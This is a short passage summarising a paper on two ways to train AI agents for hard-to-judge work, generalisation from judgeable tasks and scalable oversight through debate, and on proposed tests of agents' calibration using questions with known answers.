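The paper considers two ways to train agents for such work. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill carrying over. The other, called scalable oversight, breaks a hard question into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it in front of a human judge. But some of the easier questions will still be hard to judge, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

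Researchers could test both approaches on questions with known answers. Non-experts could supervise work that experts can grade, or agents could tackle research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Forecasts about groups of related events would show whether agents can combine overlapping evidence. Such tests could measure calibration on questions that are hard for the agents' supervisors but not for everyone. For questions that nobody can judge, we would have to assume that the same calibration holds, because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, we can't directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task whose results we can't evaluate.
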